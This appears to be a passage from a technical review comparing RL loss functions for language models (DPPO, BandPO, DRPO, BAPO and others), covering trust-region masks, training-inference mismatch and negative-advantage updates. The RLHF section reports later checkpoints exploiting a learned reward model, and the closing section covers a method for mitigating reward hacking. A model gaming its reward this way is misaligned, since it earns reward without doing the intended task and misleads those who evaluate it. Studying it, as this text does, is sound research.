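To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time. A checker graded the answers, and a stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy on these problems. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 64 problems and was used for four gradient steps. They trained in BF16, a 16-bit number format whose rounding errors make the mismatch between generation and training software easier to see.

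| Method | Mask | Cap on the ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped surrogate | none | none | collapse |
| CISPO | none | 3 | earlier collapse |
| MiniRL | PPO's, from recomputed probabilities | none | collapse |
| MiniRL, capped | PPO's, from recomputed probabilities | 3 | earlier collapse |
| DPPO | binary TV or KL, from the sampler's probabilities | none | stable, near-perfect reward |
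| DPPO, recomputed | binary KL, from recomputed probabilities | none | collapse |

In the failed runs, the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities grew until performance collapsed. Qi and colleagues conclude that a trust region is essential even at learning rates around $10^{-6}$.

#### Measuring from the sampler

The two versions of DPPO differ only in their *anchor*, the policy from which the mask measures change. MiniRL recomputes the old policy's probabilities with the training software, which separates learning from numerical error. Suppose the generation software gave a token probability 0.9 and the training software gives it 0.7 with the same parameters. The recomputed ratio is exactly 1, so the mask measures no change, although the training software's probability is already 0.2 below the one used to generate the data. If training widens this gap, a mask with a recomputed anchor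 never responds to it, because its measurement restarts with every batch.

The trust-region theorems also measure distance from the policy that generated the data. Using that policy as the anchor makes the mask respond to numerical noise, which this experiment suggests it should do. This choice of anchor also saves a pass through the model, which Qi and colleagues estimate cuts training costs by about 25%.

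#### Truncated weights

Capping the ratio at 3 made both the unclipped surrogate and MiniRL collapse sooner. Qi and colleagues suggest that the cap mostly affects rare tokens and so biases the update against them. A cap also weakens the correction for a bad token that has become much too likely, which would be consistent with the collapses in the DISPO experiments.

The result doesn't show that capped weights are always harmful. CISPO trained stably in Meta's ScaleRL study, where higher numerical precision reduced the mismatch. Qi and colleagues' larger runs with DPPO and a cap of 5 were also stable.

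#### A few updates with negative advantages

Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest mask that would stabilise the unclipped surrogate. It was enough to mask tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from the sampler's value. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose, and 0.5 failed when they measured the fall from the recomputed probabilities instead. At most 0.5% of updates met the masking condition, and rewards fluctuated more when that share rose.

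This is strong evidence that a few updates can cause a collapse, but it doesn't favour DPPO over PPO. A token that loses at least 0.5 of its probability has a ratio of 0.5 or lower, so PPO's clip would mask it too if it also measured the ratio from the sampler. GRPO with Clip-Higher measured it that way in this test, and Qi and colleagues don't name it among the methods that collapsed. The small mask works mainly because it measures from the sampler and covers bad tokens.

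### Relaxing the clip for rare tokens

The case for replacing the ratio is stronger for learning speed. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's mathematics problems, again with a checker, and removed GRPO's clip only for tokens whose sampler probability was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the model learned substantially faster than with the ordinary clip.

They then removed one end of the clip at a time for these rare tokens:

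| Limit removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Upper | entropy stays high, little gain in learning speed |
| Lower | much faster learning at first, then entropy collapse and falling reward |
| Both | fast and stable learning |

Clip-Higher relaxes only the upper limit, but most of the early speedup here came from relaxing the lower limit, which lets training reduce the probability of rare bad tokens further. This also concentrates probability on the remaining tokens. Removing the upper limit seems to offset that effect by letting rare good tokens become more likely. DPPO relaxes both limits for rare tokens.

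### Larger reasoning runs

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO and CISPO in five larger experiments, each with about 13,000 mathematics problems and a checker. Four used the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B or its base version, and one used the dense Qwen3-8B-Base. GRPO used Clip-Higher, and every method measured its ratios from the sampler's probabilities. Most runs took eight gradient steps per batch.

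DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher final accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 in all five experiments. CISPO collapsed on the mixture-of-experts base model, and GRPO collapsed on the version already trained to reason. DPPO also beat both baselines on the base model even when only the baselines used *rollout router replay*, a form of Routing Replay. Adding the replay to DPPO helped further. GRPO's entropy became very high in all five, so its failures were not the entropy collapse that Clip-Higher was designed to prevent.

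The binary and top-20 approximations performed about equally well. DPPO's advantage therefore seems to come more from measuring absolute instead of relative change in the sampled token's probability than from tracking the rest of the distribution.

DPPO was not very sensitive to its threshold in these tests. Total variation thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 gave similar results, as did KL thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15, and all of them beat the GRPO settings tried. The best threshold may depend on numerical precision. When Yao, Zhou and colleagues later tuned DPPO on the same base model, 0.15 worked best in BF16, but 0.6 worked best when both generation and training used an 8-bit format.

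### DPPO with a learned reward model

For RLHF, Qi and colleagues compared binary DPPO with GRPO using Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a learned reward model. They trained Gemma-2-9B-It on UltraFeedback, a set of prompts for open-ended tasks, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. In both cases, the reward rose faster and ended higher with DPPO.

A further run trained the Qwen model on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives win rates in per cent.

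| Model | Learned reward, step 150 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | – | 59.39 | 69.38 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 36.70 | 77.05 | 72.20 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 51.32 | 80.90 | 79.93 | 2,003 |

GRPO accounts for most of the gain in length-controlled win rate, and DPPO adds another 3.85 points. Both methods make responses shorter, so the improvement doesn't come from the judge's bias toward long answers.

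By step 450, the learned reward had risen to 70.27 with DPPO and 45.24 with GRPO. Qi and colleagues evaluated step 150 because later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval despite their higher reward, a drop they attribute to reward hacking. Choosing the checkpoint by its benchmark score may slightly inflate the results. The drop shows that optimising a learned reward faster helps only up to a point, and that DPPO's mask doesn't prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model. Like PPO's clip, the mask doesn't limit drift over the whole run.

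These experiments suggest that the form of the mask can matter in RLHF. They include no run without a mask, so they don't test whether RLHF needs one.

### Why earlier RLHF runs did not need the clip

*Back to Basics* found that removing PPO's clip did no harm, which appears to contradict the claim that a trust region is essential. The table compares its set-up with Qi and colleagues' stability test and with a run of Qwen3-4B-Base by Yao, Zhou and colleagues.

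| | *Back to Basics* | Solvable problems | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | learned | checker | checker |
| Gradient steps per batch | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Response length | about 17 to 61 tokens on average for PPO and RLOO (Llama dialogues) | up to about 8,000 tokens | up to 8,192 tokens |
| KL penalty towards the reference policy | yes | none in the objective | none in the objective |
| Without a mask | no harm | collapse | accuracy fell from 25% to 17% |

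Staleness explains only part of the difference. The policy can change more over four steps per batch than over two, but Qwen3-4B-Base also took only two and still got worse.

Training-inference mismatch is a more likely cause. In Qi and colleagues' failed runs, the mismatch grew throughout training even though every batch was fresh. *Back to Basics* doesn't report its mismatch, but its responses were short, so errors had much less room to accumulate. For the same change per token, the worst-case penalty in the finite-length bound is about 18,000 times larger at 8,000 tokens than at 60. The KL penalty in *Back to Basics* also limited how far the policy could drift over many batches.

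A low clip fraction, like the one in *Back to Basics*, doesn't show whether a run needs a mask, because at most 0.5% of updates were enough to cause a collapse in the test on solvable problems. The ablation without the clip is better evidence, but it applies to runs with short responses, few steps per batch and a KL penalty.

Calling a trust region "essential" is also too strong for reasoning. Yao, Zhou and colleagues trained without one in six settings, and performance dropped in three. In some of the others, the unclipped surrogate matched or beat methods with a mask. A mask measured from the sampler is therefore most useful in long runs where mismatch can build up, and may make little difference in short RLHF runs that sample often.

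### Clip ranges that depend on probability in BandPO

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises fixed clip ranges for similar reasons. Allowing a token's probability to rise from 0.08 to 0.48 would take $\epsilon=5$, but that setting would place no limit on the rise of a token at 0.8, so no single range suits both.

Band-constrained Policy Optimization (BandPO) calculates a range of probability ratios for each token from the sampler's probability $p$. The ends of the range are the smallest and largest ratios the token could have in any distribution within a chosen divergence $\delta$ of the sampler's. At these extremes, the other tokens keep their relative proportions, because changing them would add divergence without moving the sampled token further. The search over the whole vocabulary therefore reduces to one equation in the ratio $r$. For total variation, the solutions are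 $r=1\pm\delta/p$, which give the same range as DPPO's binary mask. For the KL direction that TRPO uses, the equation sets DPPO's binary KL divergence equal to $\delta$, so the range again matches DPPO's.

The table gives the highest probability that a good token can reach before each mask takes effect.

| Sampler's probability | PPO, $\epsilon=0.2$ | Clip-Higher, 0.28 | TV limit of 0.15 | KL limit of 0.05 |
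|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.00013 | 0.150 | 0.049 |
| 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.230 | 0.193 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | no limit | 0.95 | 0.905 |

The KL version is stricter than the fixed ranges on common tokens and much looser on rare ones. It needs a numerical solver for each token, which Li and colleagues list as a drawback, although a precomputed table could replace the solver.

They tested the KL version on mathematics problems, with answers graded by a checker and four gradient steps per batch. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 32 attempts per problem and $\delta=0.05$.

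| Model | GRPO | GRPO with Clip-Higher | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

BandPO did best on all four models, beating Clip-Higher by 0.8 to 3.1 points. Because its mask is close to DPPO's, this is useful supporting evidence from a different group. But the advantage depends on $\delta$. On the 3-billion-parameter model, setting $\delta$ to 0.03 and 0.10 gave 20.4 and 20.3, no better than Clip-Higher.

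BandPO masked about as many tokens overall as ordinary GRPO, but different ones. With fixed ranges, rare good tokens made up about 20% of all masked tokens, and up to 60% early in GRPO training. With BandPO this share was close to zero, and entropy ended at about 0.2 instead of 0.02. The tighter limit on common tokens seems to help too, since widening it to match Clip-Higher lowered the average on all four models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BandPO uses one $\delta$ for every token, although a routine connecting word and a decisive step in an argument may need different limits.

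### A penalty in place of the mask

Like PPO's mask, DPPO's takes effect abruptly and doesn't pull back a token that has crossed the threshold. In June 2026, Yao, Zhou and colleagues proposed Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), which adapts SPO's quadratic penalty to absolute changes in probability:

$$J_{\text{DRPO}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[r_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\mu(y_t\mid s_t)\,(r_t-1)^2\Big].$$

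The only difference from SPO is the factor $\mu(y_t\mid s_t)$, with $\delta$ as the threshold instead of $\epsilon$. Each token's contribution now peaks where its probability has changed by $\delta$, whatever it was to begin with. The gradient weight is

$$w=r_tA_t\Big(1-\operatorname{sign}\big(A_t(r_t-1)\big)\frac{|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\mu(y_t\mid s_t)|}{\delta}\Big).$$

For the running example with $\delta=0.15$, the weights are:

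| | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=+1$, DPPO | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| $A=+1$, DRPO | +1.17 | +1 | −0.5 |
| $A=-1$, DPPO | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| $A=-1$, DRPO | +0.17 | −1 | −3.5 |

DRPO gives rare tokens much less extreme weights than SPO does. For a good token whose probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01, SPO's weight is −49,400 and DRPO's is +93. Yao, Zhou and colleagues describe DRPO's weights as bounded, but their bound covers only the factor in the large brackets. The ratio in front of it is unbounded, so rare tokens can still dominate a batch, as they can in DPPO.

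In tests with checkers, DRPO matched or beat the best baseline in all six settings, which included mixture-of-experts models and 8-bit precision, where mismatch is larger. GRPO and SPO were often unstable, particularly in 8-bit precision. DPPO was stable on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base but learned more slowly and ended lower. In full 8-bit training, DPPO did about as well as DRPO after its threshold was retuned to 0.6.

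The ablations suggest that pulling tokens back from outside the trust region matters most. Applying the penalty only beyond DPPO's threshold worked about as well as applying it everywhere. Removing $|A_t|$ from the penalty made training less stable. KL and total variation penalties also did worse. With one sampled token, the KL penalties either cancel the policy gradient at a fixed ratio, which brings back the bias against rare tokens, or never cancel it. The total variation penalty only switches between two strengths, so it can't grow as a token moves further out.

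The reported setting makes this explanation hard to assess. The paper gives $\delta=12.5$, but a probability can't change by more than 1, so the factor in brackets stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and the penalty never pulls a token back. A caption calls 12.5 a coefficient, so it may stand for $1/\delta$, which would make the threshold a plausible 0.08.

### Predicting whether an update increases the divergence

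DPPO's mask has another inconsistency. It measures distance with a divergence, but decides whether an update increases that distance by checking the sampled token's ratio. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, calculate the direction from the divergence itself. A small step that raises the logits in proportion to the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(k)$, for sampled token $k$, changes $D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ at the rate

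$$\dot D=\big(\pi_\theta(k)-\mu(k)\big)-\sum_i\pi_\theta(i)\big(\pi_\theta(i)-\mu(i)\big).$$

The first term has the same sign as $r-1$, which is all that PPO and DPPO check. The sum accounts for the other tokens, whose probabilities must also change. The new mask blocks an update if $D_t>\delta$ and $A_t\dot D>0$.

In the three-token example, if the trainer's probabilities are now 0.4, 0.59 and 0.01, the first token's ratio is 1, so DPPO never masks it, even with the exact divergence. But $\dot D$ is about −0.17. Lowering the first token's probability would shift most of the lost probability to the second token, which is already far too likely. The predictive mask therefore blocks the first token's update if the advantage is negative and allows it if the advantage is positive.

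Zhou and colleagues report better training across model sizes and precision settings on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Their rule needs the top-K probabilities, because with the binary approximation it reduces exactly to DPPO's. The rule also predicts only the effect of a token's own update, while the actual change depends on all the other tokens in the batch too.

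## What positive and negative advantages do under each loss

Every update to a sampled token's probability also changes the probabilities of the other possible next tokens. A gradient weight of a given size can flatten or sharpen the next-token distribution, depending on the weight's sign and on how likely the sampled token already was.

### One update on the logits

Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability. The derivative of $\log p_k$ is $1-p_k$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to any other logit $z_j$. If the logits could move independently, a step of size one with gradient weight $w$ on the sampled token $k$ would change them by

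$$\Delta z_k=w\,(1-p_k),\qquad \Delta z_j=-w\,p_j\quad(j\neq k).$$

Suppose the next word is "blue" with probability 0.7, "grey" with 0.2 and "green" with 0.1. The model samples "green", which gets a weight of −1. The logit of "green" falls by 0.9, while "blue" rises by 0.7 and "grey" by 0.2. Multiplying each probability by $e^{\Delta z}$ and rescaling gives about 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. "Grey" loses more than a quarter of its probability, although it was not penalised and its logit rose, because the logit of "blue" rose much more.

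The table compares this update with three others. Entropy is in natural units.

| Update | "blue" | "grey" | "green" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| $w=+1$ on "blue" | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| $w=+1$ on "green" | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| $w=-1$ on "blue" | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| $w=-1$ on "green" | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

Rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one sharpens the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one flattens it. For small steps, penalising token $k$ raises the probability of another token $j$ only if $p_j+p_k$ is larger than the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is 0.54 here. "Grey" and "green" have a combined probability of only 0.3, so penalising either one also lowers the other.

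The factor $1-p_k$ also makes REINFORCE's positive updates shrink as $p_k$ nears 1, while its negative updates stay almost at full size as $p_k$ nears 0. Ten updates with $w=-1$ would lower the logit of "green" by more than 9.

On fresh data, the model samples a token with a negative advantage less often as the token's probability $p$ falls, so the average push on its logit, $-p(1-p)$, goes to zero.

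### The squeezing effect

A negative update can also lower the probability of tokens it doesn't penalise, such as "grey". Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). In their analysis of a softmax classifier where only the last layer is trained, a negative update always lowers the probability of the penalised token and raises that of the most likely other token. If the distribution is sharply peaked, nearly all the remaining tokens also lose probability, and the effect is stronger when the penalised token was already unlikely.

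This happens because, by the logit formula, the other logits rise in proportion to their own probabilities when $p_k$ is close to zero, whichever rare token the update penalises. Penalising a word with probability 0.00001 would move "blue", "grey" and "green" to about 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06, which sharpens the distribution over the other tokens while removing almost no probability from the penalised one.

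Ren and Sutherland checked this in a simulation with 50 classes, seven of them fairly likely. When they penalised the most likely class, its probability went mostly to the other likely classes. When they penalised a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely class gained probability and all the others lost it, including the other likely ones.

Their evidence from language models comes from training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model or a checker. The probabilities of both responses eventually fell, as did those of all the other responses they tracked. The lost probability moved to the model's most likely token at each position.

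They also tested a remedy by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that DPO would penalise text the model was likely to produce. The extra fine-tuning made the model slightly worse at first, with a win rate of 47% against the standard version. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. This supports their explanation, because the extra fine-tuning had not helped by itself.

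*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that negative gradients also occur in GRPO. But GRPO samples its bad responses from a recent policy, so most of the tokens it penalises are likely. Squeezing should matter more when the data are stale and the loss keeps penalising tokens that have become unlikely.

### Every loss in the standard cases

The next table lists the gradient weights from the earlier sections for a token that the sampler gave probability 0.4. The settings are the same as before: $\epsilon=0.2$, a cap of 1.2 for CISPO, $\lambda=\beta=1$ for the squared losses, SAPO's original temperatures, and a threshold of 0.15 for DPPO and DRPO.

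| Loss | $A=+1$, $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ | $A=-1$, $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped surrogate | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| PPO, GRPO, DAPO, DPPO, BandPO | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| PPO with rollback | +0.5 | +1 | −0.45 | +0.15 | −1 | −1.5 |
| REINFORCE, RLOO | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| TOPR | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| APA, Kimi's loss, OAPL | +1.69 | +1 | +0.59 | −0.31 | −1 | −1.41 |
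| AWR | +2.72 | +2.72 | +2.72 | +0.37 | +0.37 | +0.37 |
| CISPO | +0.5 | +1 | +1.2 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.2 |
| GPPO | +0.5 | +1 | +1.2 | −0.8 | −1 | −1.5 |
| DISPO | +0.8 | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| SPO, CFPO | +1.75 | +1 | −2.25 | +0.75 | −1 | −5.25 |
| SAPO | +0.47 | +1 | +1.41 | −0.47 | −1 | −1.40 |
| DRPO | +1.17 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.17 | −1 | −3.5 |

APA uses the ratio to the reference policy, and TOPR, Kimi's loss and OAPL use the ratio for the whole response. GSPO doesn't fit the table because it masks whole responses; within its clip range, its weights are close to REINFORCE's. REBEL's weights depend on the other response in the pair. PPO-penalty and KLPO also act directly on tokens that were not sampled.

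At $r=1$ every loss except AWR has the same weights, so these losses differ only once the policy has moved. The differences are largest for bad tokens far from $r=1$. Suppose the sampler gave a bad token probability 0.05, and the trainer now gives it either 0.0005 or 0.5.

| Loss, $A=-1$ | $r=0.01$ | $r=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped surrogate, DPPO, DISPO | −0.01 | −10 |
| PPO, GRPO, DAPO, BandPO | 0 | −10 |
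| PPO with dual clip | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, RLOO | −1 | −1 |
| TOPR | −0.01 | −1 |
| CISPO | −0.01 | −1.2 |
| GPPO | −0.8 | −10 |
| APA, Kimi's loss, OAPL | +3.61 | −3.30 |
| SPO, CFPO | +0.04 | −460 |
| SAPO | −0.01 | −0.003 |
| DRPO | −0.01 | −40 |

Only REINFORCE, RLOO and GPPO keep pushing down strongly on a token with a negative advantage when its probability is already near zero, so they are the most prone to squeezing. PPO masks the token's gradient, and in most of the other losses the gradient's weight shrinks as the ratio falls. The squared losses reverse the gradient and raise the token's probability again, although with a small $\lambda$ or $\beta$ they do so only once the token has become extremely rare.

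If the bad token has become ten times as likely, the update should lower it, but a very large weight lets one token dominate the batch. TOPR and CISPO cap the weight, and the squared losses let it grow only with the logarithm of the ratio. PPO, DPPO and GPPO set no limit, and SPO and DRPO amplify the weight further. Dual clip and SAPO's gate avoid large weights by discarding nearly all of the correction. (SAPO's two temperatures barely affect this.)

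### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that training on negative updates alone can work, despite the trouble such updates can cause. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, with eight responses per problem and a checker that scored each response +1 or −1. One version learned only from correct responses, another only from incorrect ones, and the PPO and GRPO versions learned from both.

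They measured Pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a solution at all, which depends on the diversity of its responses. The results, in per cent, were:

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
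| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on mistakes alone gave nearly all of the accuracy gain without the loss of diversity. The policy's entropy stayed close to the starting model's, but dropped quickly when the model learned only from correct responses. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small, since 53.3% and 46.7% are 16 and 14 of the 30 problems. The drop of almost six points on MATH is more convincing.

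Qwen3-4B, trained with its thinking mode switched off, gave a similar result. It reached 94.0% accuracy on MATH when trained on only incorrect responses and 93.9% when trained with GRPO. Training on only correct responses brought no improvement.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues explain this with the logit formula. A penalty moves probability to other tokens in proportion to their current probability, so it uses what the model has already learned. Because of the factor $1-p$, it also has little effect on tokens with a probability near 1, such as ordinary grammar in a wrong answer. Their analysis uses a loss on the token's probability instead of its logarithm, which adds another factor of $p$. These penalties therefore also shrink as the token becomes rare, unlike REINFORCE's penalties on stale data.

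This explanation is incomplete, because on fresh data the two kinds of training have the same expected gradient. If $P$ is the probability of a correct response, learning from correct responses maximises $P$, which is equivalent to minimising $1-P$ by learning from incorrect ones. With rewards of ±1, the two are REINFORCE with baselines of −1 and +1 respectively, apart from a factor of two. The difference in results must therefore come from sampling noise, from taking several steps on each batch, or from details such as averaging over the length of each response.

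Noise on easy problems is a plausible cause. When the model already solves a problem every time, training on correct responses still raises the probability of whichever solutions it happens to sample. Training on incorrect responses has no effect because there are none, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues also note. The updates on correct solutions cancel on average to first order, but they still tend to concentrate probability. In the three-word example, a unit reward for whichever word the model samples lowers the average entropy from 0.80 to 0.75.

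Weighted-REINFORCE multiplies the positive reward by 0.1. On MATH, it matched PPO's 76.6% with one attempt per problem and reached 96.7% with 256. On AIME 2025, it scored 10.6% with one attempt and 56.7% with 256. The paper recommends it for models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen's, because a model that rarely produces a good solution has little useful probability to redistribute.

The kind of mistake the model sees may also matter. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during a critical phase of training on labelled examples, one more negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example. It singles out near misses, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) also treats the quality of negative samples as critical, training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

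### Why stale data reverses the advice

Weighted-REINFORCE weakens positive updates relative to negative ones, while methods for stale data do the reverse. TOPR reduces the weight of bad responses as they become rarer, and Meta's Asymmetric REINFORCE (2025) lowers the baseline, which strengthens positive advantages and weakens negative ones.

The logit formula shows why the age of the data matters. Treat each response as a single choice with its own logit. If the sampler $\mu$ generated the data, the average REINFORCE push on the logit of response $y$ is

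$$\mu(y)A(y)-c\,\pi_\theta(y),\qquad c=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')A(y').$$

On fresh data $\mu=\pi_\theta$, so the push is $\pi_\theta(y)\,(A(y)-c)$ and any constant added to the advantages cancels. On stale data it doesn't cancel, and the sign of $c$, the average advantage, decides what happens:

- If $c>0$, the second term holds back any response that becomes very likely.
- If $c<0$, it pushes responses up in proportion to their current probability, whatever their reward. The rich get richer, as in the squeezing effect.

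In the earlier example, a fixed sampler chooses three actions, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The second-best action starts with a push of +0.132 whatever the baseline. With a baseline of 1, no advantage is positive, and the push grows towards 0.30 as that action's probability approaches 1. With the mean reward of 0.58 as the baseline, the push stays at 0.132. With a baseline of 0, the push shrinks to zero, and training settles at probabilities of 0, 0.83 and 0.17. A low baseline prevents the policy from collapsing onto the second-best action, but the policy still chooses that action most often because the sampler did.

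With rewards of ±1, Weighted-REINFORCE is equivalent to REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of about 0.82 and a lower learning rate. On stale data, $c$ would be negative for every problem that the sampler solves less than 91% of the time. The good results from training on mistakes alone therefore don't carry over to stale data.

TOPR's weight on a bad response shrinks as the probability ratio falls, while Asymmetric REINFORCE gives a response with a negative advantage the same reduced weight however unlikely it becomes. The shrinking weight kept TOPR stable when training on stored maths solutions, where REINFORCE collapsed. DPPO's smallest effective mask also worked by removing a few negative updates.

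### BAPO's adaptive clip ranges

PPO's clip already masks tokens with negative advantages once they have become sufficiently less likely, but it uses the same clip range for every batch. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, adjust the range at each update so that negative advantages don't dominate. They had observed that GRPO became less stable, and its entropy fell faster, as the data grew staler. Most tokens had negative advantages, and these tokens also contributed most of the loss.

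They attribute this imbalance to the model writing longer responses to difficult questions and getting more questions wrong early in training. At the first step, only length can unbalance the total, because advantages computed by subtracting the group mean sum to zero over the responses. With one correct response and three incorrect ones, the advantages are +0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each incorrect one. If the incorrect responses are twice as long and every token counts equally, negative tokens make up two thirds of the loss.

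They also show that, to first order, the change in entropy is proportional to the negative covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage, counting only tokens that the clip leaves unmasked. The table of four updates shows the same pattern. PPO's upper limit mostly masks rare tokens with positive advantages, whose updates would have raised entropy.

In a preliminary test, raising the upper limit improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy. Loosening the lower limit, which lets in more rare bad tokens, reduced performance and sped up the loss of entropy. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that removing the lower limit for rare tokens led to entropy collapse, although this change initially sped up learning in their runs.

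BAPO starts each update with a clip range of 0.6 to 1.2. It raises the upper end in steps of 0.05, to at most 3.0, and the lower end in steps of 0.02, to at most 0.9, until tokens with positive advantages reach a target contribution of $\rho_0=0.4$. Raising the upper end restores gradients to positive-advantage tokens that have become more likely, while raising the lower end masks more of the negative-advantage tokens that have become less likely.

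The target is easier to meet than it looks, because the printed formula divides the positive contribution by the absolute value of the *sum* of positive and negative contributions, which partly cancel. If positive tokens contribute 2 and negative tokens contribute −7, the formula gives $2/5=0.4$, although the positive tokens supply only $2/9$, or 22%, of the total magnitude.

Xi and colleagues took two of their own fine-tuned models, trained them on problems with checkable answers, and averaged accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

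| Model | Test | Before RL | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| 7B | AIME 2025 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| 32B | AIME 2024 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| 32B | AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

BAPO beat GRPO by 1.2 to 3.3 points, or at most one problem out of 30. Its consistent lead is encouraging, but most of the final score came from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The gap was wider on a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 66.0% on MATH after training with BAPO and 58.4% with GRPO. BAPO also did better than GRPO and Clip-Higher in separate tests at several levels of staleness.

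Xi and colleagues also warn that bad tokens with probabilities near zero can make gradients explode, because the logarithm of the probability goes to minus infinity. The logit formula doesn't support this, because the derivative of $\log p_k$ with respect to any logit never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and PPO's weight for such tokens is zero or near zero. PPO's very large negative weights come from bad tokens that have become much more likely, and BAPO's limits don't affect those tokens.

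### When the advantage has the wrong sign

None of these losses corrects for an advantage with the wrong sign. SPO and the squared losses can reverse an update, but only when the probability has moved too far. With a learned reward model, the sign is often wrong, and the update then raises the probability of a worse response.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that flipped advantage signs are a common cause of reward hacking. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), measures how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage.

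Most reward models turn a response into a feature vector $h$ and compute the reward as $u^\top h+b$, where $u$ and $b$ are the parameters of the last layer. With the group's mean reward as baseline, the advantage of response $j$ is $A_j=u^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's mean feature vector. Changing $u$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ changes $A_j$ by at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j-\bar h\|$. The smallest change that can flip the sign, which Ono and colleagues call the *certified sign-preservation radius*, is therefore

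$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

The radius is small if the response scored close to the group mean, or if its features are unusual for the group. SignCert-PO assumes the worst change of length $\epsilon$ for each response separately, which multiplies the advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. In this example $\epsilon=0.25$:

| Advantage | Distance from mean features | Radius | Multiplier | New advantage |
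|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| +1.0 | 5 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| −0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| −1.8 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.58 | −1.05 |

Ono and colleagues describe the method as down-weighting unreliable responses, but it also reverses the update for any response whose radius is below $\epsilon$, because they let the multiplier go negative. For example, the response in the third row scored slightly below average, and the method raises its probability.

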